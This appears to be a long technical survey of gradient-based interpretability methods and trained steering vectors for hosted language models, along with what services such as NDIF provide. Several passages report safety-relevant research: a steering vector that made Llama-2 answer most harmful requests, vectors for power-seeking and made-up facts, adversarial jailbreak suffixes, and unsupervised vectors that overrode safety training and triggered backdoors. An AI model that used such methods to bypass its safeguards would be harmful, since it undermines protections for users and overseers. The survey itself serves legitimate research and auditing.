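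| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | not run |

One step reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases. The exception was Pythia-410M on the name task, where the error more than doubled. The swap moves the activations so far that the second-order curve is even further from the true function than the straight line is. Shorter steps undid most of this increase in error.

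None of the methods did well on factual prompts, for reasons that are hard to explain. Integrated gradients along one head's own path should converge to that head's exact effect, but with 10 points the method's error for Pythia-410M on facts was 63.91%. On the name task, using 35 points instead of 10 raised its error from 17.26% to 18.47%. The cause could be numerical problems or a mismatch between the swap that the researchers measured and the one that the formula describes. The paper doesn't resolve this, so its figures are better evidence of which method was more accurate than of how much error is unavoidable.

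### The cost of isolating a component

*When Attribution Patching Lies* counts ten backward passes per head for both integrated gradients with 10 points and its own Hessian correction with five steps. But it calls only integrated gradients infeasible on the 8-billion-weight Llama model, where one task would take about 25 days on a graphics card. According to the appendix, the difference comes from batching. Integrated gradients moves one head at a time, so 1,024 heads at 10 points take 10,240 backward passes per prompt. The Hessian correction processes all heads together and takes each head's share from a single product.

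Batching saves a great deal of computation, but it changes what the score measures. Suppose the objective is t₁t₂, where t₁ and t₂ go from 0 to 1 as two components receive their new values. Patching either component alone doesn't change the objective, but patching both raises it by 1. The isolated second-order correction for each component is correctly zero. The batched Hessian product is 1 for each component, so each receives a correction of 0.5. Integrated gradients also gives each component 0.5 when it moves both together. The appendix's criticism of that version of integrated gradients, that it mixes in interactions between components, also applies to a batched Hessian product.

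These interactions are large in practice. For Qwen3-8B on the name task, Zhang and colleagues measured the ratio of each head's interactions with the other heads to its own curvature. The median was 5.8 among 32 heads and 77.2 among all 1,152. One remedy is to give each component's shift a random sign and average the resulting products. In the example above, each component gets 1 when the signs match and −1 when they differ, so the average is zero. But strong interactions make each product noisy, so the average needs many of them.

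The equal counts of ten passes are therefore correct if both methods isolate each head, but then the five-step correction is as impractical on the Llama model as integrated gradients. If the correction handles all heads together, it is practical, but it no longer estimates the effect of patching one head. The paper doesn't make clear which version produced its five-step Llama results, and its timing appendix covers only models with up to 2.8 billion weights.

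Exact patching also weakens the case for isolated second-order corrections. It takes only 1,024 forward passes for the Llama model's heads and has no error. An isolated correction takes at least one additional backward pass per head and is still an approximation. On Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches, although they ran the products one at a time and the patches in batches of 16.

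A researcher limited to ordinary gradients can estimate Hδ from the difference between the gradients before and after a small shift along δ. *When Attribution Patching Lies* reports in one sentence, without error figures, that this method failed for Pythia-410M on the name task but not on tasks with smaller activation differences. One step with exact second derivatives also failed there, so the result is not evidence against finite differences in particular. Precision may be a bigger obstacle on a hosted model. The paper kept its gradients at 32 bits, and rounding to 16 bits could introduce errors larger than the difference between two nearby gradients.

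A larger shift reduces the rounding problem. If the shift is the whole of δ, the corrected estimate is δ times the average of the gradients at the two ends. But the run at the far end already gives the exact answer, since activation patching measures the objective's value there. Write access therefore makes second derivatives unnecessary for a single component.

### Correcting with a few exact patches

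Guided-AP, a method by Zhang and colleagues, uses exact patches of some components to correct the estimates for the others. It relies on the observation that many components' errors on a prompt have the same sign. It computes the estimates from an ordinary gradient, then patches a small sample of components spread evenly from the smallest estimate to the largest. It then adds the sample's median error to the estimate for every unpatched component.

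Suppose five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.90. The median is 0.03, close to the error of a typical component. The mean is about 0.21, and adding it would make most of the estimates worse. The method handles the few large errors separately by using its remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates.

In the main experiments, Guided-AP makes 256 exact patches per MLP layer, 64 of them for the sample. The researchers compared it with patching only the neurons with the largest estimates for the same running time. On Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, Guided-AP's average error was 17.4% lower on the name task, 26.2% lower on factual prompts and 19.9% lower on subject-verb agreement. On Qwen3-32B, where 256 patches cover 1% of a layer's neurons, its error was 13.7% to 17.5% lower.

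The sample has to be representative. When the researchers instead used the median error of the components with the largest estimates, the total error rose in eight of nine settings.

They also timed the alternatives on a smaller set of prompts. The derivative methods corrected the 256 neurons with the largest estimates and left the others unchanged. The table gives the results for the name task, where the error is the sum of all absolute errors divided by the sum of all absolute effects:

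| Method on one Gemma-2-9B layer | Error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Exact patches for the largest estimates | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| Hessian correction, one step | 1.321% | 18.69 |
| Hessian correction, five steps | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Integrated gradients, 8 points | 1.313% | 147.10 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 |
| Exact patches for every neuron | 0% | 125.24 |

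The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than exact patching of all 14,336. It took about as long as integrated gradients, as expected if both methods isolate each component.

Guided-AP improves on attribution patching only modestly, since attribution patching was already accurate on this measure. Guided-AP and patching the neurons with the largest estimates both found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. The correction is therefore much more useful to researchers who need the sizes of many small effects than to those looking for the main components.

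Another version estimates each component's typical error from earlier prompts on the same task. With 1,600 exact measurements from 50 calibration prompts, it reduced the error in estimated average effects on factual prompts by 75% to 79%, without any patching on the new prompts. But on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%, probably because the researchers had mostly measured components with large estimates, whose errors were not typical. They project that, where calibration helps, it saves more computation than it uses after about 500 to 2,700 prompts.

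Both versions need only ordinary gradients, write access and the value of the objective after each patch. A host can make them fast by accepting many patched runs of one prompt in a single request.

### Recomputing attention and dropping layers

Kramár and colleagues identify two causes of error that a researcher can address directly. First, attention can be saturated, so that it hardly responds to small changes in a query or key but responds strongly when the query or key is replaced entirely. Second, a component's effects along different routes through the model can nearly cancel each other out.

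When the softmax is saturated, a linear estimate can underestimate the effect of a change. Suppose an attention head scores the first of two positions 6 higher than the second, so the softmax gives the first a weight of 0.9975. If swapping the query reduces the score difference to 0, the weight falls to 0.5, a change of −0.4975. The slope at the starting point is 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the change is −0.015, about 34 times too small.

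The remedy, called the QK fix, recomputes the softmax exactly with the swapped query or key, then multiplies the change in each attention weight by the gradient with respect to that weight. The effect of everything after the softmax is still estimated linearly. For all queries and keys together, this adds less computation than two forward passes.

The host doesn't have to return gradients for the attention weights, which would be a very large array for a long text. A head's output at position i is a weighted average of the values vⱼ, so the gradient with respect to the weight on position j is gᵢ · vⱼ, where gᵢ is the gradient with respect to that output. A researcher can apply the fix locally with the queries and keys from both prompts and the values and head-output gradients from the original prompt. The researcher also has to know how the model computes attention scores, including any positional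 encoding.

Gradient estimates can also fail through cancellation, when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly offset each other. Suppose a component raises the objective by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. As a remedy, Kramár and colleagues propose GradDrop, which runs one backward pass for each layer and blocks the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. It then adds up the absolute scores and divides by the number of layers minus one.

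In a model with ten layers, blocking the later layer in this example gives a score of 1.0. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.01. The scores add up to 1.08, which divided by 9 is 0.12. This result depends on how many layers the model has, so it doesn't reliably measure the size of the component's effect. But it is large enough for a researcher to notice the component and patch it exactly, which is how Kramár and colleagues intend the scores to be used.

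The two remedies, the QK fix and GradDrop, make up the method AtP*. In an example from Pythia-12B, the QK fix accounted for most of the improvement. GradDrop takes a lot of compute in deep models, since a model with 80 layers needs 80 more backward passes, though they can all reuse the same forward pass.

Later comparisons show small gains. On the layer of Gemma-2-9B in the table above, ranking neurons by these scores before patching 256 of them left an error of 1.286%, compared with 1.292% for the plain ranking. The small difference is unsurprising, because the QK fix applies to attention and the test was on MLP neurons. *When Attribution Patching Lies* reports a larger gain for the attention heads of Pythia-410M, from 4.4% to 2.9%. But the researchers wrote their own version of the method, and their description of GradDrop differs from the original. They also say it takes the same amount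 of computation as ordinary attribution patching, although the original method adds a backward pass for every layer.

### Changing the backward rules

Relevance patching, or RelP, replaces the true derivative throughout the model but still takes only one backward pass. Most of its rules use stop-gradients, which treat a value as a constant in that pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the following rules for transformers:

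- In a normalization step, the factor that rescales the vector is constant.
- In attention, the attention weights are constant, so gradients reach earlier layers only through the values.
- In an activation function of the form xΦ(x), the factor Φ(x) is constant.
- Where an MLP multiplies two computed vectors, each vector receives half of its ordinary gradient.

For linear layers, the simplest option is the ordinary derivative.

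GELU, a common activation function, shows why a wrong derivative can give a better estimate. It equals xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At x = −0.75, its value is −0.17 and its slope is almost zero. If a patch changes x to 0, the output rises by 0.17, but attribution patching predicts almost no change. RelP uses Φ(−0.75), about 0.227, as the slope and predicts 0.227 × 0.75 = 0.17, which is correct. If the patch changes x to 1, the output rises by 1.01 and RelP predicts 0.40. RelP's estimate is exact only when the new value is zero, but it still predicts a change where the true slope is almost zero.

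RelP raised the correlation with exact effects for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large to 0.956, from 0.006 with attribution patching. It also improved on attribution patching across the other models that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested, which had up to 7 billion weights. The largest gains were for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Scores can correlate highly with exact effects and still be the wrong size, since doubling every score would leave the correlation unchanged. The comparison also covers only the name task.

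Freezing the attention weights removes every effect that a component has by changing where a later head attends, so a query that matters only because it directs attention to the right name gets a RelP score of zero under this rule. Researchers who want to score queries and keys need another rule or the QK fix.

GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues, also alters the backward pass through the softmax. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies*, this removes a term that represents self-repair, in which other sources of information gain attention and compensate when one source loses it. Removing the term can improve scores for a whole circuit (a set of components or connections that together produce a behaviour) but worsen scores for single components.

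For example, suppose an attention head gives three positions weights of 4.5, 4.5 and 1 before normalization. The first two positions hold the right answer and have a value of 1, and the third has a value of 0, so the head's output is 0.9. Removing the first position lowers the output by only 0.082, to 4.5/5.5, or 0.818, because normalization increases the second position's weight. Removing both answer positions lowers the output by the full 0.9.

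| Estimated or measured drop | First position alone | Both answer positions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.082 | 0.9 |
| Ordinary gradient | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| Gradient with the total weight held constant | 0.45 | 0.9 |

Holding the total weight constant is the simplest way to remove self-repair from the gradient. This correctly estimates the joint effect of both positions but overstates the effect of one position alone more than fivefold. The ordinary gradient is more accurate for one position but misses nearly all of the joint effect.

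Consistent with this pattern, GIM raised the top-5 error in 12 of 13 cases, for example from 18.07% to 54.71% for GPT-2 on the name task. But in a separate comparison on Pythia-410M, it reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. That comparison appears to report the median over all heads, so GIM may improve the estimates for typical heads while exaggerating those for the most important ones.

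Different rules can also lead to different conclusions about the same model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares RelP with EAP-IG, which averages gradients between two prompts, on 1,000 examples of each of six tasks. The two methods' component scores on the same example had an average rank correlation of 0.36. Their circuits for the same task shared only 23% of the components that either one included, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Exact patches of the components on which the methods disagree could show which method is wrong.

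### Results on a circuit benchmark

Researchers who want a circuit care more about whether the selected parts reproduce the behaviour together than about each component's separate effect. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests this by keeping different numbers of high-scoring edges and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. Its recovery score is the area under the performance curve, so higher is better, and it can exceed 1 when circuits outperform the full model. Its deviation score measures how far performance is from the full model's in either direction, so lower is better.

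*When Attribution Patching Lies* gives the following results, with recovery before the slash and deviation after it. EAP scores edges with a single gradient.

| Model and task | EAP | EAP-IG | Hessian correction, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 1.19 / 0.0352 | 1.83 / 0.0321 | 2.24 / 0.0253 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | 0.27 / 0.0407 | 1.64 / 0.0192 | 1.76 / 0.0176 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 / 0.0857 | 1.15 / 0.0703 | 1.33 / 0.0270 |
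| Gemma-2-2B, names | 1.28 / 0.0445 | 3.29 / 0.0541 | 2.15 / 0.0544 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 / 0.0705 | 1.58 / 0.0779 | 1.97 / 0.0509 |
| Gemma-2-2B, science questions | 1.43 / 0.0368 | 1.60 / 0.0433 | 1.94 / 0.0168 |

EAP-IG had better recovery than EAP in all six cases. Its deviation was better in GPT-2 and Qwen but worse in all three Gemma cases. Averaging gradients along a path therefore helps find edges that support the behaviour, but it doesn't always produce a circuit that matches the full model's performance.

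The five-step Hessian correction beat both methods on both measures in every case except Gemma on the name task. These scores come from isolating each edge. For GPT-2's 32,491 edges, 100 examples at ten backward passes per edge would take about 32 million passes. Elsewhere, the paper reports that attribution with the five-step method took 4.5 seconds on 100 GPT-2 examples. That time can't include isolated passes for every edge, so the timing and the accuracy scores must come from different versions of the method. In the same timing test, EAP-IG took 4.9 seconds and EAP took 1.6.

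### What write access can replace

If the host doesn't offer a stop-gradient, researchers can produce one by reading an activation and writing the same value back in the next call. The forward pass gives the same result, but the written value is a constant, so no gradient passes through it to earlier layers. Kramár and colleagues note that in GradDrop, blocking the gradient through a layer is equivalent to patching in that layer's original output.

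The same technique can freeze attention weights if the researcher writes back the original queries and keys but not the values. It can also freeze normalization factors and the factor Φ(x) in an activation function if the host's software exposes them separately. Many programs compute the whole function in one operation, which would hide these factors.

RelP's rule for multiplied vectors halves the gradient, so it needs a slightly more general write operation than overwriting, which removes the gradient completely. If the host can scale the current activation and add a supplied vector, the researcher can multiply the vectors' product by one half and add half of its saved value. This halves the gradient without changing the forward result. The same operation can overwrite an activation, with a scale of 0, or steer it, with a scale of 1.

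The amount of data limits this approach, because the researcher would have to download the queries and keys and send them back. For a 1,000-token text, they take about 2.6 GB in a model with 80 layers, a residual stream of 8,192 numbers and separate keys for every head. If the host offered an option to freeze a value by name, the researcher could get the same result with a request of a few bytes.

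| Method | Access beyond plain gradients | Substitute if the host offers only general writes |
|---|---|---|
| Guided-AP | Write access and objective values | None needed |
| EAP-IG | Write access to input embeddings | None needed |
| QK fix | Queries, keys and values | Local calculation, without writes |
| GradDrop | Stop-gradient at each layer | Write back the layer's output, with one call per layer |
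| RelP | Stop-gradients and a halved gradient | Write back or scale the saved values |
| Hessian correction for one component | Second derivatives | Patch the component exactly |
| Hessian correction for all components together | Second derivatives | Shift all components slightly and compare gradients |

Write access improves accuracy the most. It lets researchers measure the error, replace the estimates that matter with exact effects, and average gradients over several points. Named stop-gradients would also be useful, since RelP's gains were large in some models and it requires little extra computation. However, the evidence for single components comes mostly from one task.

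The case for second derivatives is weaker. They improve many estimates, but for single components exact patches work better and take less compute. Second derivatives might still help to correct the estimates for all components at once, though this mixes in interactions between components. Differences between ordinary gradients might provide the same information. Nobody has published error figures for this substitute on a large model, so a host that leaves out second derivatives should at least return gradients precise enough for researchers to try it.

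## Experiments on trained steering vectors and prompts

The choice of loss affects what a steering vector achieves, but often less than the choice of layer does. In the most direct comparison, a recent preference loss improved slightly on ordinary cross-entropy, while an older preference loss did far worse. A host can support all three losses with gradients of log-probabilities. Researchers have also used objectives on internal activations to find behaviours they had not specified in advance and prompts that activate a single neuron.

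### The same vector trained with three losses

Wu and colleagues trained steering vectors on four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion weights. They compared three losses: cross-entropy on responses that contain a chosen concept, and the preference losses RePS, which they introduced, and BiPO, from Cao and colleagues. The concepts come from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, and describe sparse autoencoder features, such as "terms related to online gambling and casinos". For each concept, the training data contain 72 instructions, each with an ordinary answer and one that works the concept in. One instruction is to list minor houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire*. The ordinary answer lists them, and the gambling answer compares them to card decks and slot machines.

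To test a vector, the researchers had the steered model answer ten new instructions at 14 steering strengths. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 1.4 but a harmonic mean of 0.5, so a vector scores poorly if it forces in the concept but makes the text hard to read. The researchers used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to compute the reported score.

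| Model and layer | BiPO | Cross-entropy | RePS | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.199 | 0.663 | 0.756 | 0.698 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.173 | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.731 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.217 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 1.075 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.179 | 0.580 | 0.624 | 1.072 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | not run | 1.219 | 1.230 | 1.486 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | not run | 1.228 | 1.269 | 1.547 |

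RePS beat cross-entropy in all six cases, but by only 0.011 to 0.104. The researchers used one random seed for each experiment. When they ran two configurations three times each, the best score varied by up to 0.05, which is larger than four of the six differences. Six results in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of the gain on the larger models is uncertain.

The experiment may also favour RePS slightly. Both losses had the same number of tuning runs, but the researchers picked the three tuning concepts by training vectors with RePS and looking at the scores. RePS also learns from the ordinary answers, whereas cross-entropy uses only the answers that contain the concept, so some of the gain could come from the additional data rather than the form of the loss.

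The layer made a larger difference. In the 9-billion-weight model, the RePS vectors scored 0.892 at layer 20 and 0.624 at layer 31. The two layers had different lists of concepts, but prompting scored almost the same on both, so the layer 31 concepts were probably not much harder. A host that allowed steering at only one layer could therefore lower researchers' scores more than a host that offered only cross-entropy.

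Wu and colleagues attribute BiPO's low scores to its comparison with the unsteered model, which discourages text that is very unlikely under that model, such as an answer about noble houses that mentions slot machines. But BiPO was also trained at a steering strength of 1, while the other losses used a strength drawn at random at each step, from 2 to 20 for the Gemma-2 models. The table therefore doesn't isolate the effect of BiPO's loss. Random strengths also made the results of tuning runs vary much less, so a host should let the strength change from one step to the next.

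RePS does not outperform cross-entropy for every kind of edit. With LoReFT, which computes its change from the activation, cross-entropy scored higher than RePS on Gemma-3-12B (0.714 against 0.651). In the two Gemma-2 models, LoReFT and LoRA adapters sometimes scored higher than plain vectors, but in the larger Gemma-3 models they always scored lower. For example, the best LoRA score on Gemma-3-12B was 0.950, compared with 1.230 for a vector. More tuning might help the adapters, but these results suggest that a host of a large model could support added vectors first and more complex edits later.

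For the same concept, training with RePS and with cross-entropy produced vectors that pointed in similar directions and promoted similar tokens. When applied too strongly, the cross-entropy vectors tended to make the model repeat words, while the RePS vectors made it produce strings of recognizable phrases. The cross-entropy vectors were better at detecting whether a text contains the concept.

Cross-entropy training needs only a likelihood service, which returns the gradient of a supplied text's log-probability. The same service could also have supported both preference losses if it returned a separate gradient for each response. However, the suppression half of RePS requires more than adding a vector.

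### Preference training against averaged activations

BiPO did much better in the tests by Cao and colleagues, which mostly changed a model's attitude rather than inserting an unrelated topic. They trained vectors for Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B and compared them with CAA and Freeform vectors, which both average differences between activations. CAA takes the activations from multiple-choice questions that end in opposite answer letters, and Freeform takes them from pairs of written responses.

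GPT-4 rated the steered answers from 1 to 4 for how strongly they showed the target behaviour. For Llama-2, adding the trained power-seeking vector raised the average rating from 1.67 to 2.38, and subtracting it lowered the average to 1.20. The vector for made-up facts raised the average from 1.37 to 2.64, while the vector for accepting harmful changes to the model's goals raised it only from 1.50 to 1.62. The trained vectors moved the ratings over a wider range than CAA or Freeform did.

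The contrast was sharpest for harmful requests. Llama-2 answered none of the 100 test questions without steering or with either averaged vector, but it answered 73% with the trained vector. Cao and colleagues give a plausible explanation for why the averaged vectors failed. When they appended the letter of the harmful option to a question, the model went on to refuse in nearly every training example, so the activation at that letter did not represent a model about to comply.

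They also subtracted the vectors to defend against adversarial suffixes, strings of text that make a model more likely to answer. The suffixes succeeded 16% of the time on the unsteered model, 0% with the trained vector, 3% with Freeform and 16% with CAA. This is weaker evidence for the trained vector because the attackers had optimized the suffixes for the unsteered model, and almost any change to the activations might have made them less effective. A random vector of the same length would be a useful control.

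BiPO took more training here than in the Gemma experiments. The power-seeking data contain 642 pairs of responses. Cao and colleagues went through them 20 times in batches of four, or about 3,200 steps, while Wu and colleagues used at most 216 steps. If each step took one second on a hosted model, the longer run would take a little under an hour, which is still practical when the researcher's own machine runs the optimizer.

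Training text can be harder to get than gradients. Llama-2 refuses to write the harmful answers needed to compute the loss, so Cao and colleagues fine-tuned a copy to write them. Researchers with access only to a hosted model would need another source for such text, or permission to fine-tune the model to produce it.

In a further experiment, vectors trained on Llama-2 steered Vicuna-7B and a Chinese-language model, both fine-tuned from Llama-2. This suggests that if a hosted model is a fine-tuned version of an open model, a researcher could train a vector on the open model and ask the host only to add it, without needing gradients from the host. The experiment doesn't show that vectors transfer between unrelated models, and most secret models have no related open model.

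### Side effects and uneven results

Cao and colleagues tested whether steering vectors affect general knowledge as well as the behaviour they target, using 1,710 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 45.9% without steering and between 45.4% and 46.0% with each of four vectors added or subtracted, so any loss was too small for the test to detect.

Steering may make a model less safe. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) measures how often seven attacks succeed on steered models. A vector for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, raised the average success rate by 10.6 points. The researchers had already learned which component made the model less safe in each of the vectors for three other behaviours. Removing the average of those three components from the sycophancy vector cut the increase to 4.7 points and preserved the vector's effect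 on behaviour. Removing a component learned for the sycophancy vector itself brought the success rate below that of the unsteered model.

A host could therefore supply one precomputed direction as a partial safeguard, but full protection would require a separate training run for each vector. The researcher can remove the component with simple arithmetic before sending the vector.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) reports that steering works on average, but that its effect varies from sample to sample and is unreliable for many target behaviours. A host that returned only the average loss over a batch would hide this variation. Returning the loss for each text lets researchers see which texts the vector fails on, and adds almost nothing to the size of the response.

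### When prompting or simpler vectors are enough

In five of the six rows of the steering table, a prompt did better than any trained vector. Another language model wrote these prompts, sometimes with examples, and using them requires no access to activations or gradients. Researchers who only want a model to mention a topic such as casinos therefore have little reason to train a vector. RePS narrowed the gap between vectors trained with cross-entropy and prompts by 36% for the 9-billion-weight model at layer 20, but by only 4% and 13% for the 12- and 27-billion-weight models.

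Part of the gap came from the training data. For Gemma-2, Wu and colleagues trained vectors for mathematical concepts on mathematical instructions but tested them on general ones. Prompts involve no training, so this mismatch did not affect them. They corrected the mismatch for Gemma-3, but prompting still performed better.

Vectors trained without the end-of-response marker scored higher, and the researchers suspect this is because the judge gives longer answers higher scores. Such a bias would affect comparisons between vectors and prompts if the two methods changed answer length by different amounts.

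Prompts are much less reliable when the user tells the model to ignore them. Wu and colleagues tested this with 20 rules about form, such as a ban on writing dates in a certain format. The system prompt stated the rule, and the user asked for the forbidden format and told the model to ignore any instruction against it. The other defence used no system prompt and suppressed the behaviour with a trained vector. Higher scores mean the model avoided the format while still giving a fluent and relevant answer.

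| Model and layer | Prompt before the message | Prompt after the message | Cross-entropy vector | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.561 | 0.320 | 0.873 | 0.952 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.561 | 0.320 | 0.542 | 0.518 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 0.427 | 0.171 | 0.728 | 0.870 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | 0.275 | 0.135 | 0.700 | 0.734 |

Prompts did worse as the models grew, probably because larger models also follow the user's instructions better. The vectors resisted the attack well except at layer 31, where they scored slightly below the prompt placed before the message. Another attack filled the input with up to 200 examples of the forbidden behaviour. On Gemma-3-12B, the vector did much better than a prompt placed before the examples and about as well as one placed after them. Without an attack, however, prompts suppressed AxBench concepts better than the vectors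 did in all four models.

The case for gradients also depends on how well vectors computed without them perform. On AxBench, vectors computed as the difference between average activations with and without the concept scored 0.297 and 0.178 at the two layers of Gemma-2-2B, and 0.322 and 0.158 at the two layers of Gemma-2-9B. Vectors trained with cross-entropy scored two to four times as high. The averaged vectors' scores come from the original AxBench study, while the later cross-entropy training benefited from random steering strengths. But a trained vector from the original study scored 0.633 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, so better training settings do not explain the whole difference.

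Sparse autoencoder features scored even lower in the original study, between 0.140 and 0.191. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that these scores understate how well the features can work. It reports that features selected and labelled with a supervised procedure perform nearly as well as the benchmark's reference LoRA adapter. How researchers choose a feature can therefore matter as much as whether they optimize a vector for the task.

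Steering with a chosen feature takes only write access. But someone first has to train a dictionary on a large number of the model's activations, which a service that returns no activations would not allow. With gradients, a researcher can instead train a vector for one concept from 72 pairs of answers, which Wu and colleagues report took 5 to 8 minutes.

### Vectors trained without a target behaviour

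All the vectors above started from examples of the wanted behaviour. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* instead trains vectors to cause the largest change in a later layer's activations (see the section on training). Using a single prompt, the method found vectors that overrode the model's safety training, exposed hidden capabilities, and triggered backdoors, which are behaviours deliberately trained into a model to appear only under special conditions.

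A likelihood service could not run this search because the search has no target text. A service with user-set weights could run a related search for the vector that maximizes the divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities on a text the researcher supplies. The original search needs an internal objective because it measures the change inside the model, whereas the related search would measure it only at the tokens of the supplied text.

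An auditor could use such vectors to look for behaviours nobody has described. A vector that triggers a behaviour shows that the model can produce it, but not that it would do so in ordinary use. The vector's direction is also weak evidence about how the model represents the behaviour. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, a post from the same research programme, starts with a vector found by this method and generates others at right angles to it that have very similar effects.

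The number is surprising given the geometry. If the behaviour depended on only one direction u, each steering vector would have to work through its component along u. Two vectors at right angles can share such a component, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) share a first entry of 1. But when vectors are all at right angles to one another, the squares of their cosines with u add up to at most 1. With 800 vectors, the typical cosine is therefore at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. A typical vector would have to produce the behaviour with at most about 3.5% of its length, so the later layers either respond to very small shifts along u or respond to many different directions.

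If a host returned only one vector from its own training loop, researchers could easily mistake it for the model's only direction for writing code. They therefore need a host that lets them repeat the training under constraints they choose.

### Trained prompts

Researchers have mostly used soft prompts to improve performance on a task. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) found that soft prompts performed worse than training all the weights in small models, but matched it at 11 billion weights. Their cross-entropy loss requires only a likelihood service that accepts input vectors. The result shows how much a few input vectors can achieve in a large model, but researchers can't tell from a high task score what those vectors mean.

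Prompts made of real tokens are easier to read. Thompson and colleagues searched for 12-token prompts in Pythia-12B, using gradients to propose replacement tokens. In one experiment, they maximized the logit of a chosen next token minus the logit of its strongest competitor. For the target "dog", the search found "canine not running is shown by 1. >The". A service with user-set weights can supply the gradient of this logit difference in one pass, and a likelihood service can do so in two. The researcher has to replace the competitor whenever a different one has a higher logit.

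The same search can maximize a neuron's activation, an objective that no loss on token probabilities can express. Thompson and colleagues ran it 60 times on a neuron in layer 10 that responds to phrases such as "for example". They found that the neuron also responds to the Spanish word "ejemplo", and responds especially strongly to prompts that combine several of these phrases, such as "ie for example". People rarely write these combinations, so a researcher who only read ordinary text would probably miss them.

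The main gradient-free alternative is to run the model on a large body of text, record the neuron's activation, and keep the passages that activate it most. For the layer 10 neuron, the optimized prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the best passages from 500 million tokens, at similar fluency.

This advantage did not hold for every target. Thompson and colleagues also chose 50 random directions in the residual stream at each of seven layers and looked for prompts that aligned with them. Without a limit on fluency, optimized prompts aligned better than passages from 100 million tokens of text. When the researchers kept only reasonably fluent prompts, the passages aligned slightly better. Gradients are therefore most clearly useful for finding unusual inputs, since a search through ordinary text is often enough to show how a neuron behaves on such text.

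Optimization requires less computation than scanning text when studying a few neurons, but more when studying thousands. One optimization run evaluates 76,800 prompts of 12 tokens, or about 0.9 million tokens, and took about 200 seconds on one graphics card. Scanning 500 million tokens puts as many tokens through the forward pass as roughly 540 runs, but one scan can record every neuron at once.

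One run may not be enough. Across the 60 runs on the layer 10 neuron, the highest activation found in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, because the search often got stuck on prompts that no single-token change could improve. At 60 runs per neuron, the scan would take no more compute than optimizing prompts for nine neurons. A host that supports these searches should let researchers start them from many different prompts and process those prompts together.

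Thompson and colleagues note that a model other than the hosted one can judge the fluency of the prompts if it uses the same tokens. A researcher could run a small open model locally for the fluency term and request only the neuron's activation and gradient from the host. A single request would then not have to combine an internal objective with a loss on the output.

A prompt that strongly activates a neuron may still give a misleading picture of it. Many unrelated prompts raised the layer 10 neuron's activation to as much as 5, and the neuron responded mainly to phrases about examples only above that level. A layer 3 neuron had no clear meaning even at its highest activations, where it responded to list numbers, words for components and the word "depending". Researchers therefore need to read activations on ordinary text as well as optimize prompts, and a service that returned only the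 highest-scoring prompt would leave out much of what the neuron does.

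## What existing services and libraries provide

Two kinds of system already compute gradients for outside users. NNsight, a Python library, and NDIF, the server that runs its experiments remotely, run a researcher's code alongside an open model and can return the gradient of almost any objective with respect to almost any activation. Commercial fine-tuning services such as Tinker and Fireworks accept nearly any loss computed from token probabilities, but they use the gradients to update weights on the server and do not return them.

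### Code that runs beside the model

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe an experiment as an intervention graph, a set of operations connected to the model's own computation. A getter carries a value from the model into the researcher's operations, and a setter carries a result back into the model. In one example, a setter fixes three neurons in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B at 10 while the model processes "The truth is the". This inverts the meaning of the output, for example producing "lie" instead of "truth". A getter then retrieves the prediction.

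The connections must not form a loop, so a researcher needs a second run to write a value from a late layer into an earlier one.

NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, keeps large open models loaded and runs these graphs on them. It can spread a model such as Llama 3.1 405B over many processors, each of which receives the whole graph but holds only a slice of the weights. The server returns only the values the researcher marks for saving. In the earlier example, the residual-stream gradients for a 1,000-token text in an 80-layer model took 1.3 GB. A researcher can instead multiply them by the activation differences on the server and download 10 kB of attribution scores.

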